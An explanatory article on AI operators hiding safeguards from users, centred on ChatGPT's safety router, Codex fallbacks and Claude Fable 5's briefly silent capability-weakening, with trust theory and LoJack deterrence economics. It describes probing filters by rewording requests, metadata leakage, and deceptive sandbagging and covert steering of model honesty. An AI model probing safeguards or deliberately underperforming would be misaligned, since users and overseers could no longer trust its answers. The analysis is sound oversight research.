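# Undisclosed operator safeguards and the trust of people working alongside AI

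## What is an undisclosed safeguard, and what does trust mean here?

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system or its misuse. It is undisclosed when an organisation keeps it, wholly or partly, from people it affects. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system, or supplies it as a service, and decides which safeguards it has. Most safeguards are disclosed. Factory machines have visible red stop buttons, and shops put up signs about their cameras. But Boeing omitted from the 737 MAX pilots' manuals a system that automatically pushes the airliner's nose down, and among AI companies, Anthropic raised a similar issue with its model Claude Fable 5.

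Three kinds of safeguard cause most of the trouble when operators conceal them:

- A kill switch is a means of stopping or disabling a system, often from a distance, as when a car lender fits a device that keeps the engine from starting after a missed payment.
- A covert monitor is a person or program that observes a system or its users without their knowledge, as when a manager secretly listens in on a call-centre worker's calls.
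- A hidden backup is a second system or person that corrects or replaces the first without the knowledge of the people relying on it, as when a head cook re-seasons a trainee's soup on its way to the table.

In AI services, a safeguard can change what a user receives, for instance by weakening an answer, without the operator telling the user. This is called a silent intervention. In a visible fallback, the operator passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Both can result from a false positive, which is a harmless action or request that a safeguard treats as harmful. Someone who gets a worse answer through a silent false positive won't know there is anything to complain about.

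### Four things an operator can keep secret

An operator who keeps a safeguard secret may be hiding that it exists, when it applies, how it works technically, or whether it has acted in a particular case. Speed cameras, for example, are only partly disclosed. Drivers know that the cameras exist and what the speed limit is, but few know how the cameras measure speed or how far over the limit the police tolerate. Drivers learn that a camera has caught them when the letter arrives.

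The table shows three ways of running the same safeguard, a filter on an AI service that passes risky requests to a weaker model.

| What can be secret | Silent intervention, nothing published | Silent intervention, published policy | Visible fallback, published policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the filter exists | Closed | Open | Open |
| Which requests trigger it | Closed | Open in outline | Open in outline |
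| How it recognises them | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Whether it acted on this request | Closed | Closed | Open |

A published policy gives users limited help, because they still cannot tell whether a disappointing answer is due to the filter or to the model being poor at the task.

In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, the independent researcher Schmalbach (2026) proposes something close to the right-hand column. Each answer would come with a "route receipt", a short record of how the service handled the request. Users would see labels such as "fallback occurred" or "safety restriction applied", but not the thresholds behind them. If the operator withholds a field, the receipt must mark the gap and give a reason. It must also record when nothing happened, because a user who knows that no safety measure affected an answer can look for another cause of a problem. In April 2026 Schmalbach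 reviewed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs. He found fragments of such a record, but no platform that supplies a full, portable one for each answer. The work is a position paper with no user trial, so it shows that an operator could separate the four kinds of secrecy, but not how much users would gain.

The separation is also incomplete. A notice that a filter acted reveals that the filter exists, and someone can work out its rule by rewording a request until the notices stop. Schmalbach recognises this problem and leaves to later work the question of how operators could disclose interventions by category without teaching attackers how to probe.

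### Deep and shallow secrets

Hiding the existence of a safeguard differs from hiding its details. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrets, calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them, and deep when they do not know even that. He takes these terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced them in a 1988 book on private law. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she can neither ask about it nor decide that asking isn't worth the trouble.

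Pozen turns Scheppele's two categories, deep and shallow secrets, into the ends of a scale. He measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. On this scale, an AI operator's ability to disable a customer's system remotely would be a very deep secret if only three engineers knew of it. It would be shallower if the operator's lawyers also knew, because people with other duties may object, and shallower still if the contract mentioned "remote service functions". Because timing matters, Pozen would still call a government plan a deep secret if the public heard of it immediately after officials had carried it out. A customer who first hears of a kill switch on the day the operator uses it is in the same position.

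Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Everyone assumes that AI companies take some safety measures, so no safeguard is a deep secret when described that broadly. Far fewer people may expect a particular service to deliberately give worse answers on a particular subject. Pozen uses the example of the atomic bomb: wartime Americans expected their government to develop weapons, but hardly anyone outside a circle of experts could have foreseen a nuclear one. He has no formula for choosing how broadly to describe a secret and relies on what people had notice of and could reasonably expect.

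The same test applies to published rules about secrecy, such as the order that governs how American officials classify documents. These rules make each secret shallower, since the public at least knows the process, but they have much less of this effect on a secret that nobody would have expected under them. A sentence in a company's terms of service saying "we may apply safety measures" has the same weakness, because it gives fair notice of a spam filter but very little notice of a hidden human reviewer.

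Pozen writes about states, whose citizens can claim information simply because they are citizens. Customers have no such general claim on a company, but the distinction still applies to companies because Scheppele's own examples were all disputes between private parties.

### Hidden from whom

A secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others at the same time, so it matters whom the operator is keeping it from. The five main groups are attackers, who would evade the safeguard if they understood it; customers, who use the service; employees, who work with or alongside the system; buyers, the organisations that acquire a system and may depend on it for years; and regulators, who supervise the operator on the public's behalf.

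An operator that wants to hide a rule from attackers usually has to hide it from customers too, since an attacker can open an account like anyone else. But the operator can brief regulators and auditors in private, so Schmalbach gives auditors the fullest version of his receipt and lets them review the sensitive parts in a controlled setting.

Employees differ from the others on the list because a safeguard aimed at a machine can also affect them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Operators have good reason to log what agents do, but agents in an office exchange messages with people, so the log also records what those people write. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents in companies, auditing starts automatically with each new agent and covers both people's and agents'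 messages to each other. The log captures prompts and responses, and can include references to the files involved. A company can use a further tool, which replaces user names with pseudonyms by default, to scan both sides' messages for unethical communication.

Microsoft says the logs for its assistant Copilot include which user was involved, when and where. In its deployment guidance, it rates the effect of AI audit logging on staff as low because logging "operates transparently; end users are not affected". Here "transparently" has its engineering sense, that users notice nothing, which is nearly the opposite of its everyday sense. Microsoft documents the logging publicly, but a worker whose employer has never mentioned it may well not know about it, so whether the log amounts to a covert monitor depends on the employer.

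In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe their program Agent Detector, which checks staff computers every hour for AI agents that the company has not approved. It never reads content, and when it finds an agent it shows the user a notice to acknowledge. They still call it a monitoring device, and point out that hourly findings about one person add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent.

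They also recommend a silent first phase, so that the company can count false positives before notices start interrupting people. This is a sensible precaution, because two simpler detection rules each flagged four of nine harmless workloads in their tests. Agent Detector flagged none, but the set of tests was small and run on one computer. For their own pilot study, they plan to inform and consult staff before running the program silently. Staff would know that the detector exists, but not when it has found something.

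A log that leaves out the content of requests can still help someone infer sensitive facts about the people who made them. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examined records of which AI model handled each request, with the text of the request removed. Given twenty such records for each of two people, one who often asks medical questions and one who never does, the method would pick out the one who often asks about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is exploratory. It rose to 92%, an upper estimate, when the records came from a router that labels requests by subject. A company that logs its filter's fallbacks, even just to check the filter, would hold much the same kind of records.

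### Trust in people and trust in machines

The usual definition of trust in research on organisations comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). A person trusts another party when she is willing to be vulnerable to it because she expects it to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control it. Trust is narrower than cooperation, since a worker may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. It also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction but won't trust him with bad news.

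In this model, people judge whether someone is trustworthy by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence, which can vary from one field to another. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and consistency between words and actions counts towards it. A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, before people have had much chance to observe benevolence.

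They built the model to describe one individual's trust in another at work, and it fits whole companies less closely. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, cites a finding that trust in a supervisor follows the three judgements, while trust in an organisation depends more on whether employees feel supported and fairly treated. The model is still useful for companies because fairness and support are close enough to integrity and benevolence.

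Lee and See also ask whether people trust a machine as much as it deserves. People can trust a system beyond its capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust a system too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system to the degree that it is reliable.

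Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Researchers tend to blur the two when they measure them. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical experiment varies how trustworthy a system is and records how much its users rely on it. The same paper holds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, not if the two happen to match. Work on AI still uses both Lee and See's account and the one based on ability, benevolence and integrity. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), for example, takes calibrated trust from the first and also draws on the second.

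A hidden safeguard can make a user's trust poorly calibrated because the user sees the combined results of the machine and the safeguard but attributes them all to the machine. Suppose that an AI assistant gets 80 answers in 100 right, and that an unseen reviewer corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes. The user sees 95 right answers and relies on the assistant accordingly. That does little harm while the reviewer is working, but when the reviewer is off duty, the user's confidence is 15 points too high. Silent interventions can also make users trust a model too little. If a filter secretly sends some of a user's requests to a weaker model, the user may conclude that the stronger model is poor and stop using it, even for requests the filter would never redirect.

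Discovering an undisclosed safeguard can also damage trust in the operator. Lee and See match each of the three judgements about people to a kind of information about machines. Ability corresponds to what the machine does, integrity to how it works, and benevolence to why its designers built it. They argue that trust suffers when what people have inferred from one kind of information does not fit what they observe. Someone who finds out about the unseen reviewer faces such a mismatch. She may think better of the operator's ability, because somebody was catching the mistakes, but worse of its integrity if the operator had passed the answers off as the assistant's own. A covert monitor also bears on benevolence, because the person being monitored can take it as a measure against her.

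An undisclosed safeguard can miscalibrate a user's trust from the first day, even if she never learns about it. The operator's integrity comes into question only if the secret comes out. A kill switch is an unusual case because, as long as nobody uses it, the machine performs exactly as its user believes. Her only mistake is leaving out the people who can switch the machine off when she estimates how likely it is to stop.

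## What happened when AI companies hid safeguards from their users?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI twice and Anthropic once ran a safeguard that changed which model answered a user, or how well it answered, without saying so in the answer. OpenAI had announced the one in ChatGPT weeks before users noticed it, and Anthropic had described its own in a document released with the model. Because both had been disclosed, most of the anger was about users being unable to tell when a safeguard had been applied to them.

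### ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025

ChatGPT offers several models, and a program called a router can pick one for each message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a question at length before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and had been harder to trick. The post did not mention notifying the user.

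On 27 September someone posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The model's name appeared in the technical data that accompanies each answer. The next day the pseudonymous user Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* and found that the router reacted to far more than distress. It switched models after a friendly remark and a question about "Nexus", the persona Lex had given the chatbot. In one pair of messages, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

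The model names in the data are good evidence that the router switched models on messages with no sign of distress. Lex's explanation, that the router was policing any personal or emotional exchange, has weaker support. It is based on one person's chats, parsed with help from another AI model, and a router that takes the whole conversation into account may have reacted to something earlier than the word "Nexus".

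OpenAI responded the same day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a "safety routing system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system routed each message separately, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

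The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than the "acute distress" mentioned in the September post. It also reported signs of a second hidden destination for prompts that might be asking for something illegal. Turley's offer to answer anyone who asked was of limited use. Users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask, and because routing happens separately for each message, the answer tells them little about the next one.

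Many of the angriest users were paying subscribers who had chosen a particular model and wanted to keep it. They could not turn the routing off, as Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and one of them called the model menu "basically UI theater". The menu was misleading because it showed a choice that the service could override without any sign on the screen. The replacement model was not necessarily worse, and a person in crisis may well have received a better answer from a slower and more careful model.

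In October 2025 OpenAI changed its routing to send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), this applied if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to the router. The rule about telling users stayed much the same. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* quoted the company as promising that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users" which model was active.

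### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. A model that can find and repair a security flaw can usually also help someone exploit it, so OpenAI screened requests for possible cyber misuse and sent flagged ones to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI began doing this before it had notices in place to tell users, and the screen flagged some users by mistake.

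A programmer in that position has fewer clues than someone whose chatbot suddenly changes its manner. Code from an older model looks like any other code, and a fault in it may not surface for weeks. She may spend an afternoon rewording instructions that did not cause the fault.

OpenAI now shows a message on screen when such a safeguard acts, returns error codes to developers whose software uses its models, and lets people appeal if they think they were wrongly flagged. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns developers that suspicious activity can lead to an error, limits on which models they may use, or the loss of their account. It recommends that they attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. It also points life sciences researchers to a special access programme with fewer restrictions.

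An error code reaches the developer's software, but not necessarily the person using it. If a company builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model and the API refuses a pupil's question, the pupil sees whatever the company chooses to show, which may be only "try again later". OpenAI has disclosed the safeguard to the company, but the pupil depends on the company to pass that on.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

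Anthropic released one new model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, because the model was unusually good at hacking and research biology. In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas the safeguards covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests in each area. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. It warned that the classifiers were tuned cautiously and would sometimes flag harmless requests, but said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback to the older model.

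Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch post and described it only in the system card, the document of test results and safety measures that it publishes with each model. The passage was in section 1.5, on page 13 of 319. The safeguard concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing specialised chips.

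*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage in full. Anthropic wrote there that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Fable itself would go on answering, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods as examples of how it would do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The operator might, for instance, add an instruction that the user never sees.
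- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations while it is working on an answer, to push it towards or away from some kind of behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional or selected weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and leaves the rest alone. An operator can then switch the altered behaviour on for some requests only.

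With all three, the user still gets a fluent answer from the model she asked for. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) noted from the same passage that Anthropic expected the interventions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company also expected them to change little else in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed on page 13 that the safeguard existed, roughly what triggered it and what sort of thing it did, but users could not find out whether it had acted on their own requests. Much of the coverage blurred this distinction. The phrase "secret sabotage" circulated, suggesting that Anthropic had told nobody about the safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would originally "default to a less capable model", although Anthropic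 had specifically ruled that out and adopted it only afterwards.

Even so, the disclosure was thin. Someone who read only the launch post would have found a list of three areas and a promise of notice, and would reasonably have concluded that there was no fourth. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair. In Pozen's terms, the secret was shallow for the few people who read system cards closely and much deeper for everyone else.

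#### The backlash

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, was one of those few. On the day of the launch, he posted the passage under the title *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), which Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, passed on the next day. Ready was not trying to build a frontier model, but he had trained his own software for ranking search results and could not tell whether the rule covered work like that.

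Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that people who agree on little else objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reaches the AI part of a project. Goldman also recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year that changes Anthropic quietly introduced to its programming tool, Claude Code,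 had made it worse.

Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other three areas. Anthropic told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

#### Why Anthropic had chosen silence

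Anthropic's reasons for restricting this kind of work differed from its reasons for hiding the restriction. In the system card, it argued that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, but said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop people who are willing to break them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that after the reversal, Anthropic also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude for work such as optimising their own AI chips.

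None of that explains the silence, since a visible fallback would have withheld the same help. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a statement to developers in which Anthropic gave its reason. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough to release takes time. An invisible one could be aimed more narrowly, which would let the company release Fable quickly with "very few false positives". On Anthropic's account, users were better off not knowing, because the alternative was a cruder filter that would catch many more of them. Whether secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat is a separate question.

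When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already run into one. The commenter had asked Fable to check some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the service had switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter said the resulting work was good, and that they would not have noticed the switch if the service had not told them.

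#### What users see now

How much users learn today depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically and display a notice naming the model that answered. The main API does not switch automatically. It blocks the request and returns a reason in a standard category. Developers can arrange for another model to take over, and the response then records the change. These details come from the current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which differs from the version that caused the uproar. According to a changelog entry of 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the safeguards and rewritten section 1.5 to match.

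In a later section of the card, on model welfare, Anthropic still describes the old design, calling it "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic had dealt with the resulting signs of distress by the launch, but the failures give some idea of what "limiting effectiveness" involved during development.

### The objections to silent weakening

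The most practical objection was that users couldn't report false positives from a safeguard they didn't know about. When a safeguard is visible, the people it catches by mistake complain, and the operator can use their complaints to correct it. Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which often flagged harmless requests, had improved this way, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. With a silent safeguard, the operator loses both the information in those complaints and much of the pressure to act on it.

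On Wednesday of the same week, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?", and one of Fable's visible safeguards, the biology classifier, sent the question to Opus 4.8. Fable was answering normally by the time the article appeared, though the reporter may not have prompted the correction, since Anthropic was adjusting its filters anyway. The mistake was easy to spot only because a notice appeared. If the safeguard had silently weakened Fable's answer instead, the reporter would have received a slightly poor paragraph about protein and would not have questioned it.

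Anthropic could have replied that it does not depend on complaints. It keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, and says this is partly to find false positives, so staff could have checked a sample of flagged requests. That would have caught the obvious errors but fewer of the borderline ones, because a request for help in spreading a training run over many machines may read the same whether it comes from a rival company or a university laboratory. Staff often could not tell from the text which it was, although the user would know. The 0.03% figure does not settle how accurate the safeguard was either. It is an estimate of how many requests the safeguard would affect, and an unknown share of those could have been mistakes.

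Critics also feared that Anthropic could widen the safeguard without anyone outside the company noticing. Users might sense that the model had become worse at certain tasks, but they could not tell a wider safeguard from an ordinary decline in quality. The contract left plenty of room for a wider safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services to build competing products, including to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms", which, read literally, covers almost the whole field.

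Publishing the safeguard's limits gave Anthropic a reason not to expand it much. The company had put a narrow target and an estimate of the traffic in writing, and a large expansion would have made that document false. A company that has just filed to sell shares to the public has strong reasons to avoid false statements about its main product. That incentive works fairly well against a deliberate, dramatic change, but much less well against drift. Ready notes that he now adapts models for a travel app, and that such models counted as frontier research five years ago. The phrase "frontier LLM development" could stay the same while the work that a classifier associates with it spreads into ordinary software companies.

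Another objection was that hidden safeguards give users reason to doubt every poor result. Ready describes someone who gets bad advice on a machine-learning problem and cannot find out whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and that these researchers were reluctant to use Fable at all. Much safety research involves training and modifying models, so it is similar to the work that Anthropic wanted to restrict.

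For most people this worry was out of proportion. If one answer in twenty is poor for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard affects 3 requests in 10,000 and spoils every one of them, it accounts for only about one poor answer in 170, so a programmer who blamed it for a bad answer would nearly always be wrong.

However, the safeguard may have affected a few organisations much more than the average suggests. Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than one organisation in a thousand. If nearly all of them came from those organisations, and each sent no more traffic than the average customer, the safeguard would have affected around three in ten of their requests or more. Even if they sent ten times as much traffic, it would have affected about 3%. A researcher who suspected that her laboratory was among them had good reason to doubt her results, and researchers at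 other laboratories had no way to confirm that they were unaffected. The doubt therefore spread far beyond the organisations affected by the safeguard, and Anthropic's estimate did not account for that.

When a model weakens its answers on some tasks without notice, researchers testing it can mistake the weakening for a lack of ability. Visible fallbacks let them separate the two. For example, on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic reported that Fable had hit a safety refusal and handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials, which explains at least part of the gap. Outside testers can count fallback notices in the same way, but they would have had none to count if the weakening had been silent.

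The last of the main objections was about motive. Anthropic called the restriction a safety measure, but it also handicapped the company's competitors. Lambert raised this objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on the day of the launch. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for hacking and biology, even if they were annoying, but he could not understand why frontier development did not get the same kind of classifier. He thought the policy would have been easier to support if Anthropic had treated every danger alike. The exception looked to him like an attempt to entrench the company's lead.

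Anthropic had a reasonable case in reply. It had described its worry about speeding up less careful developers in a risk report in February 2026, four months before the launch, so it did not invent that reason at launch. Its restriction on distillation is also evidence against Lambert's reading. Distillation is the most direct way for a competitor to profit from someone else's model, so if Anthropic had hidden its safeguards wherever its commercial interest was strongest, it would surely have hidden that one. Instead, it restricted distillation openly, with a notice each time.

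Still, a safety motive and a commercial motive would lead to much the same restriction here, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by looking at the rule. Making the safeguard visible did not answer this objection. Howard complained that the leading company keeps for itself a use it denies to others, and that complaint applies equally to a visible restriction. Willison welcomed the notices and added that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Lambert credited the company with a quick change, but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

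### Rules for a model and rules for a service

Fable's silent safeguard also plausibly worked against one of Anthropic's published commitments, according to *Notes on Inference Integrity* by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the effects of advanced AI. The paper quotes Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it aims for in training. Under the quoted line, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (performing below its ability on purpose).

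Whether it broke the commitment depends on what "Claude" refers to. If Anthropic adds a steering vector that makes the model worse at designing chips, the model may still give the best answer it can, and its training hasn't changed. If the Constitution is read as a set of rules for the model, it may not have been broken. Either way, the user relied on a published promise of honest effort and received an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Rules for a model describe what the company tries to produce in training, but the user deals with a whole service, in which other programs can change the request before it reaches the model, change the model while it runs, or choose a different model.

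In the launch post, Anthropic reported its tests of how often Mythos 5 deceived people or helped with misuse, and reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That inference is sound as long as nothing added to Fable changes how it behaves, and promises about a model have the same limitation. Anthropic had evidently seen the problem, because the first version of the system card contained a footnote about the alignment of models running under the silent safeguard. It deleted the footnote when it removed the safeguard. In the same card, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. An engineer at a rival company who got a poor answer would have found it hard to tell whether the model was doing this on its own or Anthropic's policy was the cause.

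Forethought worries more about what else an operator could do with the same technique. A model trained to be honest could become less honest whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question, and one trained to be impartial could start to favour a company or a government. Such changes would be easier to hide than changes in training, because the operator could introduce and withdraw them quickly and apply them to one group of users or even a single person. Once companies had the technique, governments might also press them to use it. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Anthropic did disclose its own rule, but the Fable case shows that the technique was ready for use in a major product. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use it in secret and publish rules for whole systems as well as for models.

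A company can also use the layer around a model to follow its own published rules. When Turley defended ChatGPT's router in 2025, he said its purpose was to deliver answers in line with the Model Spec by passing a delicate message to whichever model would handle it best. On that view, OpenAI was using the router to keep its promise about how its models behave. The subscribers who complained felt that OpenAI had also implied a promise to them by offering a menu that let them choose a model.

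## Does secrecy make a safeguard work better?

Anthropic argued for a silent safeguard because people can probe a visible one. The strength of this argument depends on whether the safeguard is meant to deter attempts or to stop or catch people who make them. Surprise often helps to catch people, but a safeguard cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. Most safeguards do some of both, so secrecy can make a safeguard better at catching people but worse at deterring them.

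### A simple model of inspection

A tram passenger who skips the fare gains g if no inspector comes and loses L if one does. If inspectors check a share p of journeys at random, she can expect to make (1 − p)g − pL by dodging, which is positive only when p is below g/(g + L). With a fare of €1 and a penalty that costs her €9, she can expect to lose money by dodging once inspectors check more than 10% of journeys.

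Now suppose that 1,000 passengers face this choice for one journey each.

| What inspectors do and passengers know | Passengers who dodge | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 15% at random; passengers know the rate but not which journeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check 15% at random; passengers suspect nothing | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Check 15%; passengers know which journeys | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Check 5% at random; passengers know the rate | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

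The inspectors do the same amount of work in each of the first three rows. If they hide that they exist, they catch 150 people and deter nobody. If they publish their timetable, they deter only the passengers on the journeys they check. They do best by announcing the checks but keeping the timetable secret.

The 150 catches in the second row are still useful for estimating how common fare dodging is. Unannounced checks are good for this because announced ones change the behaviour they are meant to measure. But 150 people with fines will talk about them, so a hidden check that punishes people soon becomes known and begins to deter others. A silent intervention like Fable's never becomes known this way, because the people it catches don't know it happened.

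In the last row, the checks are too rare to deter anyone, and advertising them without giving the rate may not change that. Passengers respond to the rate they imagine, while the number of catches depends on the real one. A sign saying "inspectors work on this line" could lead people to imagine a rate of 20% or 2%, and regular passengers will learn roughly what the rate is from experience.

The model assumes that everyone weighs the odds and has the same amount at stake. A passenger who could save €3 or lose the same €9 has a threshold of 25%, so they would keep dodging at 15%. Even a well-advertised safeguard therefore has to catch some people.

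### LoJack, a public device in secret places

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards that an installer hides in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Anyone could buy one in the American cities where it was sold, so its existence was no secret. But the cars carried no sticker, so thieves could not tell which ones had it.

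Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how LoJack affected car theft. Their data cover 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study. The company had to work with local police, so the device arrived city by city, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt could therefore follow thefts as LoJack reached some cities and not others. They also gathered data on each city's economy, police and age distribution, which also affect theft.

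They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. A LoJack did not make its owner's car less likely to attract a thief, but it raised the chance of recovering it if it was stolen from about 60% to 95%. Owners and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and everyone else with a car nearby shared the rest.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. We can't attribute all of that to LoJack, since crime rates were changing quickly in those years. But other crimes hardly changed when the device was introduced, which suggests that these cities weren't simply becoming safer.

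The result is surprising because only about 2% of cars had a LoJack after five years in a market. In the inspection model, a 2% chance of detection deters only someone with at least 49 times as much to lose as to gain. A teenager taking one car for a joyride may well ignore those odds. A chop shop, which breaks up stolen cars for parts, can't ignore them because it handles many cars, and a single LoJack is enough to lead the police there. According to the slides, if 3% of cars have the device, a shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one of them, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance.

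This reasoning applies only to thieves who know about LoJack, because a thief who had never heard of it would treat every car as unprotected. Thefts could still fall, but only because the police caught more thieves and closed more chop shops. The arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack was three times the rate for those without it, and the police broke up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles with its help.

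Suppose that thieves take 3% of cars each year. They would take nine of every 300 cars with LoJack, while the city as a whole would have 100 fewer thefts. If arrests alone explained that drop, the arrests after each of those nine thefts would have to prevent about 11 others. That is possible when a stolen car leads police to a busy chop shop, so arrests may account for a good part of the effect. City-wide theft figures cannot show how much is due to arrests and how much to deterrence.

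There is better evidence from Mexico that thieves respond to what they know. Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in four states there, and its dealers advertised it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft risk before and after. The risk fell by 48% for the protected models, with no clear change for other models. Arrests and closures would probably have protected other models too, so thieves seem to have been avoiding the cars they had heard about.

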